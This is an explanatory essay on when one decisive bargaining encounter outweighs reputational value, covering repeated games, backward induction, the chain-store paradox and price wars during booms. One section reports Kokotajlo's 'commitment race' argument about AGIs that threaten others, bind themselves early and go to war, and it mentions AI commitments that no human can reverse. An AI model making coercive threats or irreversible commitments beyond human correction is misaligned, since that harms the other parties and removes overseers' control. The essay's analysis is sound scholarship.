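# When a Single Decisive Bargaining Encounter Outweighs All Future Reputational Value

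## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An actor's reputation is what others expect it to do, based on what it has done before. Reputation is valuable because it changes how others treat the actor, and much of the restraint in everyday bargaining comes from people not wanting to damage theirs. That restraint depends on there being later encounters in which reputation matters. If one encounter is worth more than everything that comes after it, an actor may gain more by seizing what is at stake, or by giving way to someone who seizes it, than it could lose from a damaged reputation.

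A pupil refuses to give her lunch money to a stronger bully, even though refusing will hurt, because she thinks that if she pays today she will be paying all year. Suppose instead that a rival threatens war unless a government gives way once, over something that settles everything afterwards. The dispute might be over a technology that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all others and keep doing so. The government may still refuse, but it will need a reason other than the fear of further demands, because yielding would leave the rival little more to demand.

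### Repeated games and the weight of later encounters

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A one-shot game is a single interaction that doesn't affect anything later. In a repeated game, the same players expect to meet again in similar situations, which can change which choice is best for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry gives the example of a cartel of four firms that agree to keep prices high by limiting their output. Any one of them would earn more by exceeding its quota while the other three kept to theirs, and if they dealt with each other only once, all four would cheat and the cartel would collapse. But because they expect to compete for years, the others can undercut a cheating firm for long enough to wipe out its gain, so the agreement can hold.

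How much later punishment matters depends on the discount factor, which is the present worth of one unit received one encounter later. It combines patience with the chance that there will be a later encounter. Suppose the pupil's lunch money is $3, a beating is as bad for her as losing $10, and her discount factor is 0.95. Suppose also that paying once means paying every day, and that refusing once ends the matter. If there were only today, she should pay, since $3 is less than $10. But a daily loss of $3, with each day counting 5% less than the one before, adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.95) = $60, so she should take the beating. Refusing remains the better choice until her discount factor drops below 0.7, where the whole stream of payments is worth less than $10. The weight that later days carry in today's choice is usually called the shadow of the future.

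The pupil's sum assumes that the bully will draw conclusions from what she does. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, survey the models that explain why anyone would draw such conclusions. They begin with the observation that people distrust a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform but trust a similar deal from an established jeweller. In their first example, a firm sells to a new customer in each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys a customised or a standard product. If the customer buys the customised product, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. If the customer buys the standard product, the firm earns 0 from high effort and 1 from low effort. Low effort always earns the firm one unit more, so in a single sale a customer who understands this buys the standard product and the firm earns 1.

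Now let customers believe there is a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, meaning a player that always acts in one fixed way, here with high effort. An ordinary firm can imitate it. Each time customers expect low effort and observe high effort, they raise their estimate of that chance, and they cannot be surprised in this way very often before they start buying the customised product. If the firm is patient enough, no equilibrium of the game leaves it with a payoff near 1. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own while the others keep to theirs.)

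In the example, cheating a trusting customer brings the firm one extra unit in every period. This constant gain matters here because it rules out a single order so large that the firm could cheat once and retire.

### Commitment and the game of Chicken

A commitment binds an actor to an action, either by making it impossible to back out or by leaving them worse off if they do. This can be an advantage against an opponent, though never for someone choosing alone, who can always ignore an option they dislike. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a landowner wants a neighbour's plot at a low price and threatens to build a foul-smelling sewage plant beside it. The neighbour should ignore this threat, because the plant would harm the landowner too. But if the landowner first signs contracts to supply farmers with treated sewage, with an escape clause that applies only if he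 enlarges his land, the threat becomes credible and the neighbour has a reason to sell.

Commitments can equally well support a bargain that both sides want, for example by making a promise credible when nobody would otherwise believe it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on getting AI systems to cooperate, distinguishes unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can use alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. The problems come mostly from unilateral devices.

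The standard illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) gives these payoffs, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Going straight is better against a driver who will swerve (4 rather than 3), but swerving is better against one who is certain to go straight (2 rather than 1). So each driver wants to be the one whose mind nobody can change, and a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other has in effect won. A driver can't escape an insistent opponent by declining to play, because declining amounts to swerving.

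Throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken works only if the opponent sees it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically retaliate against any nuclear attack, but keeps it secret. The secret machine deters nobody, and it destroys the world when an attack sets it off.

### The commitment race

If the first driver to get rid of the steering wheel wins, both drivers have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) generalised this worry in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In a commitment race, each side tries to bind itself first so that the other must adapt.

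The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, a narrower term here than in ethics: agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and give no weight to history, including whether someone's malice produced their present options. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they give in to credible threats whenever doing so has the better expected outcome. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. An agent commits first, in this sense, if the other learns of its commitment before settling its own, which need not match the order in which they commit in time.

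Kokotajlo grants that this rarely succeeds in ordinary life, because the stakes are low enough for reputation to dominate. In his example, even a consequentialist will refuse to give a bully lunch money if paying would lead to much more bullying. But sometimes, he writes, "the stakes are high enough, or the reputational effects low enough", for this protection to fail, and those are the cases that matter for decisive bargaining. Either condition can be sufficient, so a large prize can outweigh the value of a good reputation even when many people are watching, and a modest prize can do so when hardly anyone is. He offers no model or estimate of either threshold.

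Committing early is also dangerous for both sides. Two drivers playing chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment will crash. In Kokotajlo's AI version, two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems about as capable as people across most kinds of work) each resolve, before they have met, to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. This solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. The two rules can produce different divisions in the same bargain. When the AGIs meet years later, each finds the other a bully by its own standard, and they go to war because they use different but respectable definitions of fairness.

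Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such a stupid commitment, because each gains by committing before the others do, although they would do better collectively if they all took time to learn more. The race pushes them to decide while they still know too little. He also suggests that agents would want to become updateless, which roughly means following the policy that looked best before they learned their situation. This amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

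Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so we shouldn't expect worse from AGIs. Two of his replies bear directly on reputation. Some AGI bullies may be harder to retaliate against than any human is. And an AGI may not believe that it lives among other powerful agents who will bully it if it shows weakness. The pupil refuses because others at the school might try the same thing tomorrow, but an AGI that expects to meet only one serious rival, once, has no later bullies to deter.

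Kokotajlo labelled the post "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", and said that he was not certain the problem was a big one. His argument is about a type of agent that people often do not fit. Someone who would fight rather than be robbed, whatever the consequences, is not a coward in his sense. The idea has nonetheless stayed in circulation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions "extreme pressures" on AI agents to defect in high-stakes situations. It also warns that the obvious remedy, binding an AI agent to cooperate, may be credible only to the extent that no human can reverse the commitment. This gives people a reason to hand over control, and incompatible commitments could then set off a race. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between powerful AIs, was more hopeful about the ability to make binding commitments in an April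 2026 research agenda. It suggested that AIs that could bind themselves credibly, for instance by deploying subagents with auditable instructions, might be able to cooperate in high-stakes negotiations in ways that people cannot.

### What reputation does for each side

In the schoolyard, a reputation for bullying hurts the bully in his dealings with everyone else, and concern for reputation gives the victim a reason to refuse him. Both effects are weaker when the stake is very large.

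Suppose that classmates who hear of the theft will stop lending the bully things and stop picking him for teams, a loss he values at $40. He will risk that for $3,000 but not for $3.

The victim's reason to refuse was to avoid later payments worth $57 (the full $60 less today's $3). If today's stake is a thousand times larger, the bully wants something worth $3,000 to her and threatens harm as bad as losing $10,000. The later lunches are still worth $57, so yielding costs her $3,057 in all. Refusing costs $10,000, so she yields. Her reputation is worth as much as before, but that is now too little to change her decision. The bully can do the same sum, which makes the demand even more tempting to make.

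Reputation can fail to justify refusing a bully's demand when the stakes of one encounter are large relative to those of later ones. If the victim expects more demands with equally large stakes, a reputation for refusing is worth more to her, and refusing may again be worth the pain. She would also refuse, regardless of reputation, if what the bully wants were worth $12,000 to her. If he had already bound himself to carry out the threat, her refusal would hurt them both.

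Reputation can motivate aggression as well as restrain it. A government may refuse to bargain for hostages so that terrorists have less reason to take more. The same reasoning gives a kidnapper grounds to harm a hostage when nobody pays, because the next family will hear about it. In the game of Chicken, a driver known never to swerve makes the other driver swerve. Stories still circulate that President Nixon had the CIA try to persuade Soviet leaders that he was insane or often drunk, so that they would believe he might retaliate even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the persistence of such stories shows that people grasp the logic, even if none of the stories is true.

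Repeating the game does not solve this problem. The folk theorem implies that a long repeated game can sustain a huge range of stable outcomes, including lopsided ones that one player maintains by threatening to punish any departure. Kokotajlo cites the theorem to argue that whoever commits first can come out ahead even when reputation matters a lot.

When an encounter outweighs the future, some threats also become less credible. A kidnapper who will never take another hostage gains nothing by harming this one after the ransom has failed to arrive. If he wants the family to believe him, he needs some other way to commit himself to carrying out the threat. This is why commitment races are relevant to decisive encounters. Reputation is a commitment device, probably the most common one, and actors who can no longer rely on it have more reason to look for a substitute and to find it before the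 other side does.

### Three ways an encounter can stand alone

An encounter can be effectively one-shot because it is the last, because its stakes are far larger than those of the rest, or because it removes the other players.

If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish cheating in it, so players gain by cheating. The players can foresee this, so good behaviour in the second-last round brings no later reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Solving a game from its last move to its first is called backward induction. The argument depends on the players knowing which round is the last, and even some doubt about that can keep cooperation going for a while. The pupil's calculation changes in the same way on her last day at the school, when she should pay because she has no more lunches to protect.

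An actor facing one encounter with unusually high stakes still has later encounters ahead. It will meet the same people again, or others who have heard what it did, and will be worse off for it, but it accepts that loss for the immediate gain. Reputation can support a commitment only while it is worth more than the gain from sacrificing it in any single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of that condition failing, in which the members of a society wake up to find that their treasurer has left overnight with the funds. The treasurer's good name was real and had probably taken years to build, but the funds had grown to be worth more than it was.

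In the remaining case, the act itself prevents later encounters that would otherwise have taken place. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) builds this into the rules of an experiment with language models. Two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing, without knowing how many periods there will be, and any attack ends the game at the close of that period. The best result for an agent is to attack a passive opponent, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while passive. An uncertain ending would normally favour cooperation, but here the agent under attack gets no later turn to retaliate. An attacker can therefore be held back only by the value of the peace it would end and the chance that the other side attacks in the same period.

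Early analysts of the Cold War reasoned about nuclear weapons in much the same way. A president whose country is already in ruins gains nothing by retaliating, so the other side should disregard the threat of retaliation and strike first. Each power can see that the other has this incentive, so each has a reason to strike before the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls those analysts "almost certainly mistaken" to the extent that they treated the standoff as a one-shot game of this kind. The nuclear contest was part of larger struggles for power, and it is far from clear that either side ranked destroying the other as its best outcome.

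A decisive encounter is one whose stake exceeds the value of all later encounters, or one that determines who takes part in them. A crisis can look decisive to one side but not the other, as when a government expects to survive defeat, and so still has a reputation to protect, but its rival expects to disappear. Each side bargains according to what it believes, even if it is mistaken. Kokotajlo's AGI might wrongly think that no other powerful agents are watching, and it would then bargain as though none were.

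## When one stake outweighs the value of all later encounters

The pupil who weighs a beating against a year of stolen lunches is using a rule that also explains why people keep agreements no court will enforce. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considered dealings in which each party decides for itself whether to continue. A party stops if it gains more by stopping now than the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing. Telser's 1987 book chapter of the same name explains that no outsider judges whether a breach took place, whether it was deliberate or how much harm it did, so the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the breach. The chapter opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should break his word when keeping it would be against his interest. Under Telser's rule, that ruler keeps his word as long as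 the dealings he would lose are worth more to him than the breach.

### The restraint condition

Call the gain from overreaching in the present encounter the stake. Suppose that an actor who overreaches then loses an amount v in every later encounter, because others remember what it did and treat it worse, and let d be its discount factor. The loss in the next encounter is worth v·d today, the loss in the one after that is worth v·d², and so on without end. These terms add up to v·d/(1 − d), so the actor holds back as long as

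stake ≤ v·d / (1 − d).

With v = 0.5 and d = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 9.5, so an actor would overreach to gain 10 but not to gain 1. The same calculation with v = $3 gives $57 for the pupil's later lunches.

The threshold is very sensitive to the discount factor when that is close to 1:

| Discount factor | Largest stake that a loss of 0.5 per later encounter can protect |
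|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 |
| 0.999 | 499.5 |

Many results about repeated games show that, for a given stake, players can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough. But if an actor's patience is fixed instead, there is always some stake large enough to make it stop cooperating.

A large stake violates the condition only if it is large relative to the later losses. If two great powers bargain over enormous stakes in every encounter, their later losses are enormous too, so they are in the same position as two shopkeepers who always bargain over small sums.

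Here v is the difference that today's conduct makes to the value of a later encounter, not that value itself. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), works through an example with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual loyalty to mutual betrayal. Each earns 5 per round if both stay loyal and 0 if both betray, and a player who betrays a loyal partner earns 10. Suppose both follow the grim strategy of staying loyal until anyone betrays and betraying forever afterwards. A player who betrays then gains 5 now and loses 5 in every later round, so anyone with a discount factor of at least 0.5 does no better by betraying than by staying loyal.

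The grim strategy is the harshest punishment available in that game, and any forgiveness lowers the threshold. If others treat the offender worse for only three encounters and then forget, the threshold in the first example falls from 9.5 to about 1.35. A stake of 1 is still safe, but by a small margin.

The condition can also hold for one party and not the other. If one side's discount factor is 0.95 and the other's is 0.9, a stake of 6 tempts only the less patient side, and the more patient side has to bargain with that in mind.

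### A known last round

A known end removes the protection that future encounters give a present stake, at least when a single encounter has only one equilibrium. If ten encounters remain after this one, losing 0.5 in each is worth about 3.8 today, which is more than a stake of 1, but backward induction shows that the threat of those losses isn't credible.

John Nash was apparently the first to see that repeating the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times does not help players cooperate, whereas patient players can cooperate if the repetition never ends. He made the point in private correspondence, according to *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). Merrill Flood quoted the correspondence in a 1952 paper that also reported an informal session of 100 rounds.

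MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Repeated Games* show the reasoning with a two-round game. In each round, mutual loyalty gives each player 5, mutual betrayal gives each 1, and a lone betrayer gets 6 while the victim gets 0. Both players betray in the second round, whatever happened in the first. Each therefore expects 1 from the second round, and adding 1 to every first-round payoff doesn't change which choice is better, so both betray in the first round too. The same argument works for any fixed number of rounds, however high the later stakes are, because v is zero when nothing a player does now affects what happens later.

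The best-known example comes from *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a working paper published as an article in 1978. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them nothing.

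In the last of the 20 towns, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market and the last rival enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore wouldn't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town, where the chain also shares. Common sense suggests instead that the chain should fight early entrants to deter the rest. If it fought in three towns and the other 17 rivals then stayed away, it would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing in all 20.

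Rasmusen points out that the chain always fighting and nobody ever entering also looks stable, since neither side could gain by changing its plan alone. But this lasts only because nobody tests it. If a rival did enter the last town, the chain would be willing to share the market. No similar pair of plans can sustain loyalty in the prisoner's dilemma, because someone would always gain by betraying in the last round that both sides planned to play loyally.

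Selten accepted the logic but doubted that well-informed people would act on it, or should be expected to. He proposed that people make decisions on several levels of reasoning, so someone can understand the logical solution and still do something else. Robert Rosenthal replied in 1981 that a player should assign a probability to every later choice in the game and reason backwards from those probabilities. In the first town, fighting costs the chain 2, and each rival it scares off later is worth 3. If fighting made each of the other 19 rivals just 4 percentage points more likely to stay out, the chain would gain 2.28 on average and should fight. With only one rival left to scare off, fighting would have to raise the chance of that rival staying out by more than 66 percentage points.

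Kamiński (2017) writes that such criticism, together with experimental evidence, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games. Economists also found that deterrence returns if rivals suspect the chain is a commitment type that always fights. These objections are strongest far from the end, where backward induction depends on a long series of guesses about what others will infer. In the last round it takes only one step, so the objections offer little help to a player who faces the largest stake in that round.

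### A spike in the stakes with a future behind it

A very large stake can come before the last encounter. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner asked how a sudden jump in demand affects firms that tacitly keep prices high. Their longer working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), explains the mechanism in detail.

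In each period, several identical firms observe the level of demand and then set their prices simultaneously. The firm with the lowest price can sell as much as it likes. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they split the profit equally, but any one of them can charge slightly less and take the others' shares too. The others respond by selling at cost from then on, so no firm earns any further profit.

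Demand in one period does not affect demand in the next, so a boom raises the gain from cheating today without changing the punishment, which depends on average future demand. If the boom is big enough, the gain is larger than the punishment.

The firms can foresee this, and their best response is to lower their price together. Suppose two firms each earn 0.5 per period from high prices and have a discount factor of 0.95, so that the future is worth 9.5 to each. A boom that nobody expects to recur would bring each firm 10 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercut the other would then gain another 10 and lose the future 9.5. If they instead cut the price together until each earns only 9.5 from the boom, undercutting gains no more than it loses, so neither firm cheats and the punishment is never triggered.

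Even if the boom were worth 100 to each firm, they could keep only 9.5 each, because the value of the future limits how much they can share peacefully, and a bigger boom doesn't raise that limit. In a market, the rest goes to customers through lower prices. Rivals who compete for territory or power have no customers, and they may use up much of the rest in the struggle.

Rotemberg and Saloner also describe a cruder version of their model, in which firms can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one. The firms know that the monopoly price can't hold in a large boom, so each expects the others to charge the competitive price and does the same. The monopoly price returns when demand falls back to normal. Rotemberg and Saloner note that this version supports collusion in fewer states of demand, because firms that earn nothing in booms have less future profit to protect.

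A spike in the stakes can interrupt cooperation without destroying it, because everyone expected the fight and nobody treats it as a breach. Reputations could survive for the same reason. If people assume that anyone would grab a large enough prize, someone who does so reveals little about how he will behave over small ones.

How large the spike must be depends on how much one firm can gain by cheating. With two firms and a discount factor of 0.95, the monopoly price holds unless a boom is more than 19 times as profitable as an ordinary period. With 16 firms, a boom about 27% more profitable than normal is enough to break it, because a cheating firm takes the shares of 15 others. If expanding output quickly becomes expensive, a cheating firm can't serve the whole market. In that case, if the firms hold their price steady through a boom, the temptation to cheat falls, because a cheating firm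 could already sell all it wanted to in an ordinary period, while firms that don't cheat sell more during the boom.

Rotemberg and Saloner found support in the price wars among American railways in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, which happened when demand was high. They also found it in cement prices, which tended to fall when building activity rose. Economists had generally believed that price wars break out in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner conceded that a model could show recessions causing price wars, and based their argument on the data.

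The result depends on the boom having no effect on future demand. If strong demand today meant strong demand for years, the punishment would grow along with the temptation, and the firms might not need to lower their price.

### A spike that ends the relationship

Now suppose the two firms expect one very large order in round 20, after which the market will close for good. The monopoly price would earn them 10 each on that order. But neither can be punished later for undercutting, so they compete the price down to cost and earn nothing. They will do this however they behaved in round 19, so neither can punish the other for undercutting in that round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as in the chain store's case, so the firms never cooperate.

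A passing boom costs the firms at most the profit from that boom, while the closing order costs them the profit from all 20 rounds, including the 19 ordinary ones. The unravelling doesn't depend on the size of the order and would happen even if the order were worth 0.1. The size does affect how much the firms lose in the final round.

One could resist this conclusion by supposing that people settle for slightly less than the best result they could get. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) discusses models in which players who ignore small gains can cooperate through most of a game with a known end. It also reports the standard objection that a gain that is small compared with the whole game may be large compared with what remains of it. In the closing-order example, someone willing to pass up a gain of 0.5 in round 12 might well take a gain of 10 in round 20.

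### Endings without a date

Most relationships have no scheduled last round. If a relationship has the same chance of ending after each encounter, the discount factor can include that chance. Rasmusen calculates this factor by multiplying the probability that the game continues by the present value of a payment certain to arrive one period later.

Suppose that patience alone would give a discount factor of 0.95, and that each encounter has a 1 in 19 chance of being the last. The continuation probability is then 18/19, and d = 0.95 × 18/19 = 0.9. With v still at 0.5, the restraint condition gives a threshold of 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 4.5. A chance of about 5% that the encounters end has cut the largest safe stake by more than half. If that chance were one half, the threshold would be about 0.45, and even a stake of 1 would no longer be safe.

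The game in this example is certain to end, but it behaves like an endless one because the players always expect 18 more encounters on average, however many they have already had. Backward induction can't be used because it has to start from a round known in advance to be the last.

Rasmusen contrasts this with a game that will end at an uncertain date before a fixed limit. Suppose the players know only that the game will end within ten rounds. If they reach the tenth, they know it is the last, so they don't cooperate. In the ninth, the game either ends immediately or continues to a round in which nobody will cooperate, so the players have no future cooperation to lose and don't cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as it does with a fixed end date. Uncertainty about the end date protects cooperation only if there is always a reasonable chance of further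 rounds.

The chance of continuing may also vary from round to round, and the players may see it before they act. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, summarises a 1996 result by Baye and Jansen for this case. The players cooperate when the current discount factor is high and act selfishly when it is low. They lose almost nothing by doing so as the average discount factor approaches 1, provided that very low values are extremely rare. The price wars follow the same pattern, since a sudden drop in the value of the future tempts players in the same way as a sudden rise in the stake.

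### A future that shrinks

A steady decline is more damaging. Benoît and Krishna give an example with no last round, in which the discount factor starts near 1 and falls towards one half without ever reaching it. Each player earns 2 per round if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one defects, the defector earns x and the other loses 3.

If x is 5, nobody ever cooperates, however slowly the discount factor falls. Once d is close to one half, losing 2 in every later round is equivalent to losing about 2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 2 today, while defection gains 3. The restraint condition therefore fails, and the players defect from some distant round onwards. In the round before that, they have no future cooperation to lose, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, including the first, even if the chance of continuing was 99% then.

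If x is 4, the gain from defecting is 2. The discount factor always stays slightly above one half, so the future is worth slightly more than 2 and cooperation can last. Benoît and Krishna show that when the discount factor falls slowly enough, the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. They conclude that knowing whether a game is finite or infinite tells us rather little about it. In this example, players can go from complete cooperation to none when the temptation changes by 1.

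When the continuation probability falls to zero over time, cooperation always unravels if the players have a finite number of actions and the single-round game has only one equilibrium. In any combination of actions other than that equilibrium, some player can gain at least a fixed amount by cheating, and the value of all future rounds eventually falls below that amount.

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, found the exact condition under which cooperation survives in one class of games. In these games, players can adjust their behaviour by very small amounts, as firms can adjust output, and would all gain by departing together from the one-shot equilibrium. If two firms each cut output slightly, their shared benefit is roughly proportional to the cut, but the gain from cheating is roughly proportional to its square. As future encounters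 lose value, the firms can therefore cooperate a little less each time and keep the gain from cheating below what they stand to lose.

This works only if the continuation probability declines slowly enough that the sum of ln(δₜ)/2ᵗ over all rounds does not diverge to minus infinity, where δₜ is the continuation probability in round t. Even a probability that falls to a tenth of its previous value every round (0.1, 0.01, 0.001) meets this condition. But if each round's probability is the square of the previous one (0.1, 0.01, 0.0001), the decline is too fast, and the players act selfishly from the beginning.

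Rivals who expect their dealings to taper off can gradually scale down their cooperation, but they can't divide a prize that only one side can hold. If such a prize comes up late, the temptation to seize it is as large as ever, and the rivals have little future cooperation left to lose.

### When doubt about the date helps

People sometimes hope that rivals who don't know when the decisive encounter will come will have to keep behaving well. Whether this works depends on what ends the relationship.

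Suppose the two firms' market has a 1 in 19 chance of closing after every round for an unrelated reason, such as a change in the law. Their discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 4.5. If an order worth 4 to each firm arrives, they can hold the monopoly price, because they will probably meet again however they handle this order.

Now suppose the large order itself closes the market, again with a 1 in 19 chance of appearing in any round. Before it appears, the firms behave much as in the first case, because the ordinary temptation of 0.5 is far below the threshold. When it appears, both firms know there will be no next round, so the continuation probability and the threshold fall to zero. An order worth 4, which was safe in the first case, now breaks their cooperation, and so would one worth 0.1. Uncertainty about when the large order will appear therefore sustains cooperation only in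 the earlier rounds, when little is at stake.

If the firms learn five rounds ahead when the order will arrive, they stop cooperating as soon as it is announced, because from then on they are playing a game with a known last round. Early warning therefore shortens the period of cooperation.

This result assumes that both sides know the date and that each knows the other knows it. Salmi studied a partnership in which each of two partners privately knows when she will leave but not when the other will. They repeatedly choose whether to work or shirk. A partner who works loses some amount, and the other gains more than that amount. The partnership ends when either partner leaves.

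Suppose a partner knows that the next round will be her last. She will shirk in that round but wants her colleague to work. He will, if he is still there and she hasn't let him down, because he doesn't know she is leaving. So she works now to keep his trust for one more round. If the two leaving dates are independent, the partners can cooperate under the same conditions as if neither knew their own date. If working has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, they can cooperate when each has at least a 58% chance of staying for another round.

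Cooperation is harder to sustain if the partners' deadlines are linked. A partner who is about to leave suspects that her colleague is about to leave too and will shirk in the next round whatever she does. In the same example, the simple plan of working until someone shirks fails once there is a 50% chance that the partners share a deadline. Salmi found a more complicated plan that still works. Both partners work at first, and as each nears her own deadline, she shirks in randomly chosen rounds, so her colleague is unsure how near the end is. If the relationship is likely to be long, this plan can sustain cooperation unless the partners are certain to share a deadline.

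According to Salmi, *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known* (Neyman, 1999) shows that small inconsistencies in the players' beliefs are enough to overcome backward induction in finite games. So a deadline does its full damage to cooperation only when it is common knowledge. Salmi suggests that organisations about to restructure might do better to tell employees privately than to announce it publicly.

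This kind of protection is unlikely to work when the stake is decisive. If one side can see the prize coming and believes the other can't, it may keep cooperating for a while to avoid revealing what it knows. But once the prize is available, both sides can see it. Even in Salmi's most favourable case, a partner who has reached her own last round always shirks.

### Known ends with something left to withhold

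Backward induction works only if the last round has a single equilibrium. If it has several, players can agree in advance that earlier conduct will decide which one they play, so today's behaviour affects the future even though everyone knows when the game will end.

MIT OpenCourseWare works through a two-round game in which each player has three possible actions. One pair of matching actions gives each player 1 and another gives each player 3, and both are equilibria. A third pair gives each player 4, but it isn't an equilibrium, because either player could switch and get 5. The players can still reach it in the first round by agreeing to play the equilibrium that gives 3 each in the second round if both kept to the plan, and the one that gives 1 each otherwise. Keeping to the plan then gives a player 4 + 3 = 7, while cheating gives 5 + 1 = 6. This is the restraint condition again, with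 a stake of 1 and a later loss of 2. Play in the final round must still be an equilibrium, so no such agreement can get either player to make a sacrifice there.

A weakness of the threat is that, after someone cheats, both players are supposed to accept 1 when each could have 3. They would be better off forgiving the cheating, and a player who expects to be forgiven has no reason not to cheat.

Benoît and Krishna generalise the idea by treating any repeated game as a finite stretch of play followed by an end-game. They show that a long stretch can sustain nearly every outcome that an infinite game can, if the end-game contains a large enough threat. In one of their examples, each player in a prisoner's dilemma can gain 3 by cheating. At the start, each pays a small sum into a joint bank account, which grows to 8 by the end. Each then names a division of the money, and they receive it only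 if their answers match. Equal shares of 4 are stable, and so is a division that gives everything to one player. A player who expects to get nothing after cheating would therefore lose 4 to gain 3. Benoît and Krishna suggest that pensions, and even the gold watches some companies give to retiring employees, may work in the same way.

The sum held back can be tiny compared with the players' total earnings, but it has to exceed what they could gain by cheating near the end. A retirement gift of a gold watch may keep an employee honest about his expenses in his final week, but it would not keep him from emptying the company's accounts.

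Institutions can also outlast the people in them. Benoît and Krishna describe models in which each player has a known lifespan, but the generations overlap, so the group has no known last round. Older members cooperate for rewards in their last years, and younger members provide these rewards because they hope to receive them in turn. A decisive encounter that ended the game for all generations at once would remove the younger members on whom the arrangement relies.

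Chicken has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so a decisive final game of Chicken can deter cheating in earlier rounds. If the payoffs given earlier are multiplied by ten, the driver who goes straight gets 40 and the one who swerves gets 20. If both have behaved well, they toss a coin for who swerves, which gives each an average of 30. If one has cheated, he has to swerve, so cheating lowers his expected payoff by 10. Unlike in the MIT example, the injured side has no wish to forgive, because it gets 40 by punishing him. A larger final stake makes this threat stronger. But the arrangement works only if both drivers expect past behavior to decide who swerves, and a driver who gets rid of his steering wheel first can take the 40 even if he has cheated.

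## Reputation when a loss can remove a player for good

Selten's chain store shares the market in every town because its rivals know exactly what it wants. Two papers published together in 1982 dropped that assumption. In one of them, *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) supposed that rivals see a small chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it would rather fight a newcomer than share with one. A tough chain always fights, so if an ordinary chain shares even once, every later rival learns that it is ordinary and enters. The ordinary chain therefore has a reason to fight early on, even though fighting loses money, so that rivals keep thinking it may be tough.

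Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, got the same pattern from a slightly different doubt. Their chain always earns more in a given town by sharing the market than by fighting, but rivals allow for a small chance that it follows some simple rule, such as fighting everybody. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the pattern can arise even if every rival knows the chain is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the others know it. Each then expects the chain to fight to impress the rest. In every version, as Milgrom and Roberts point out, an ordinary chain has reason to fight only if there are later rivals to deter.

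### When the chain cashes in its reputation

Suppose there are 20 towns and rivals initially believe there is a 1 in 10 chance that the chain is tough. A rival earns nothing by staying out, gains 0.5 if it enters and the chain shares the town, and loses 0.5 if the chain fights, so it enters when it thinks the chance of a fight is less than half. An ordinary chain earns 2 in a town if no rival enters, earns nothing if it shares, and loses 1 if it fights. Kreps and Wilson's solution is as follows.

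In the first 16 towns, even an ordinary chain would certainly fight, so nobody enters. In the 17th, an ordinary chain would fight with probability 7/9. Including the chance that the chain is tough, a price war is 80% likely, so this rival stays out too.

In the 18th town, an ordinary chain would fight only one time in three. The overall chance of a price war is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so the rival enters. If an ordinary chain doesn't fight, it saves the cost of a price war but loses its reputation, and the last two rivals will enter. If it fights, the belief that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which is just enough to make the 19th rival indifferent between entering and staying out. If that rival also enters and meets a price war, the belief rises to 0.5, which makes the last rival indifferent because an ordinary chain never fights in the last town.

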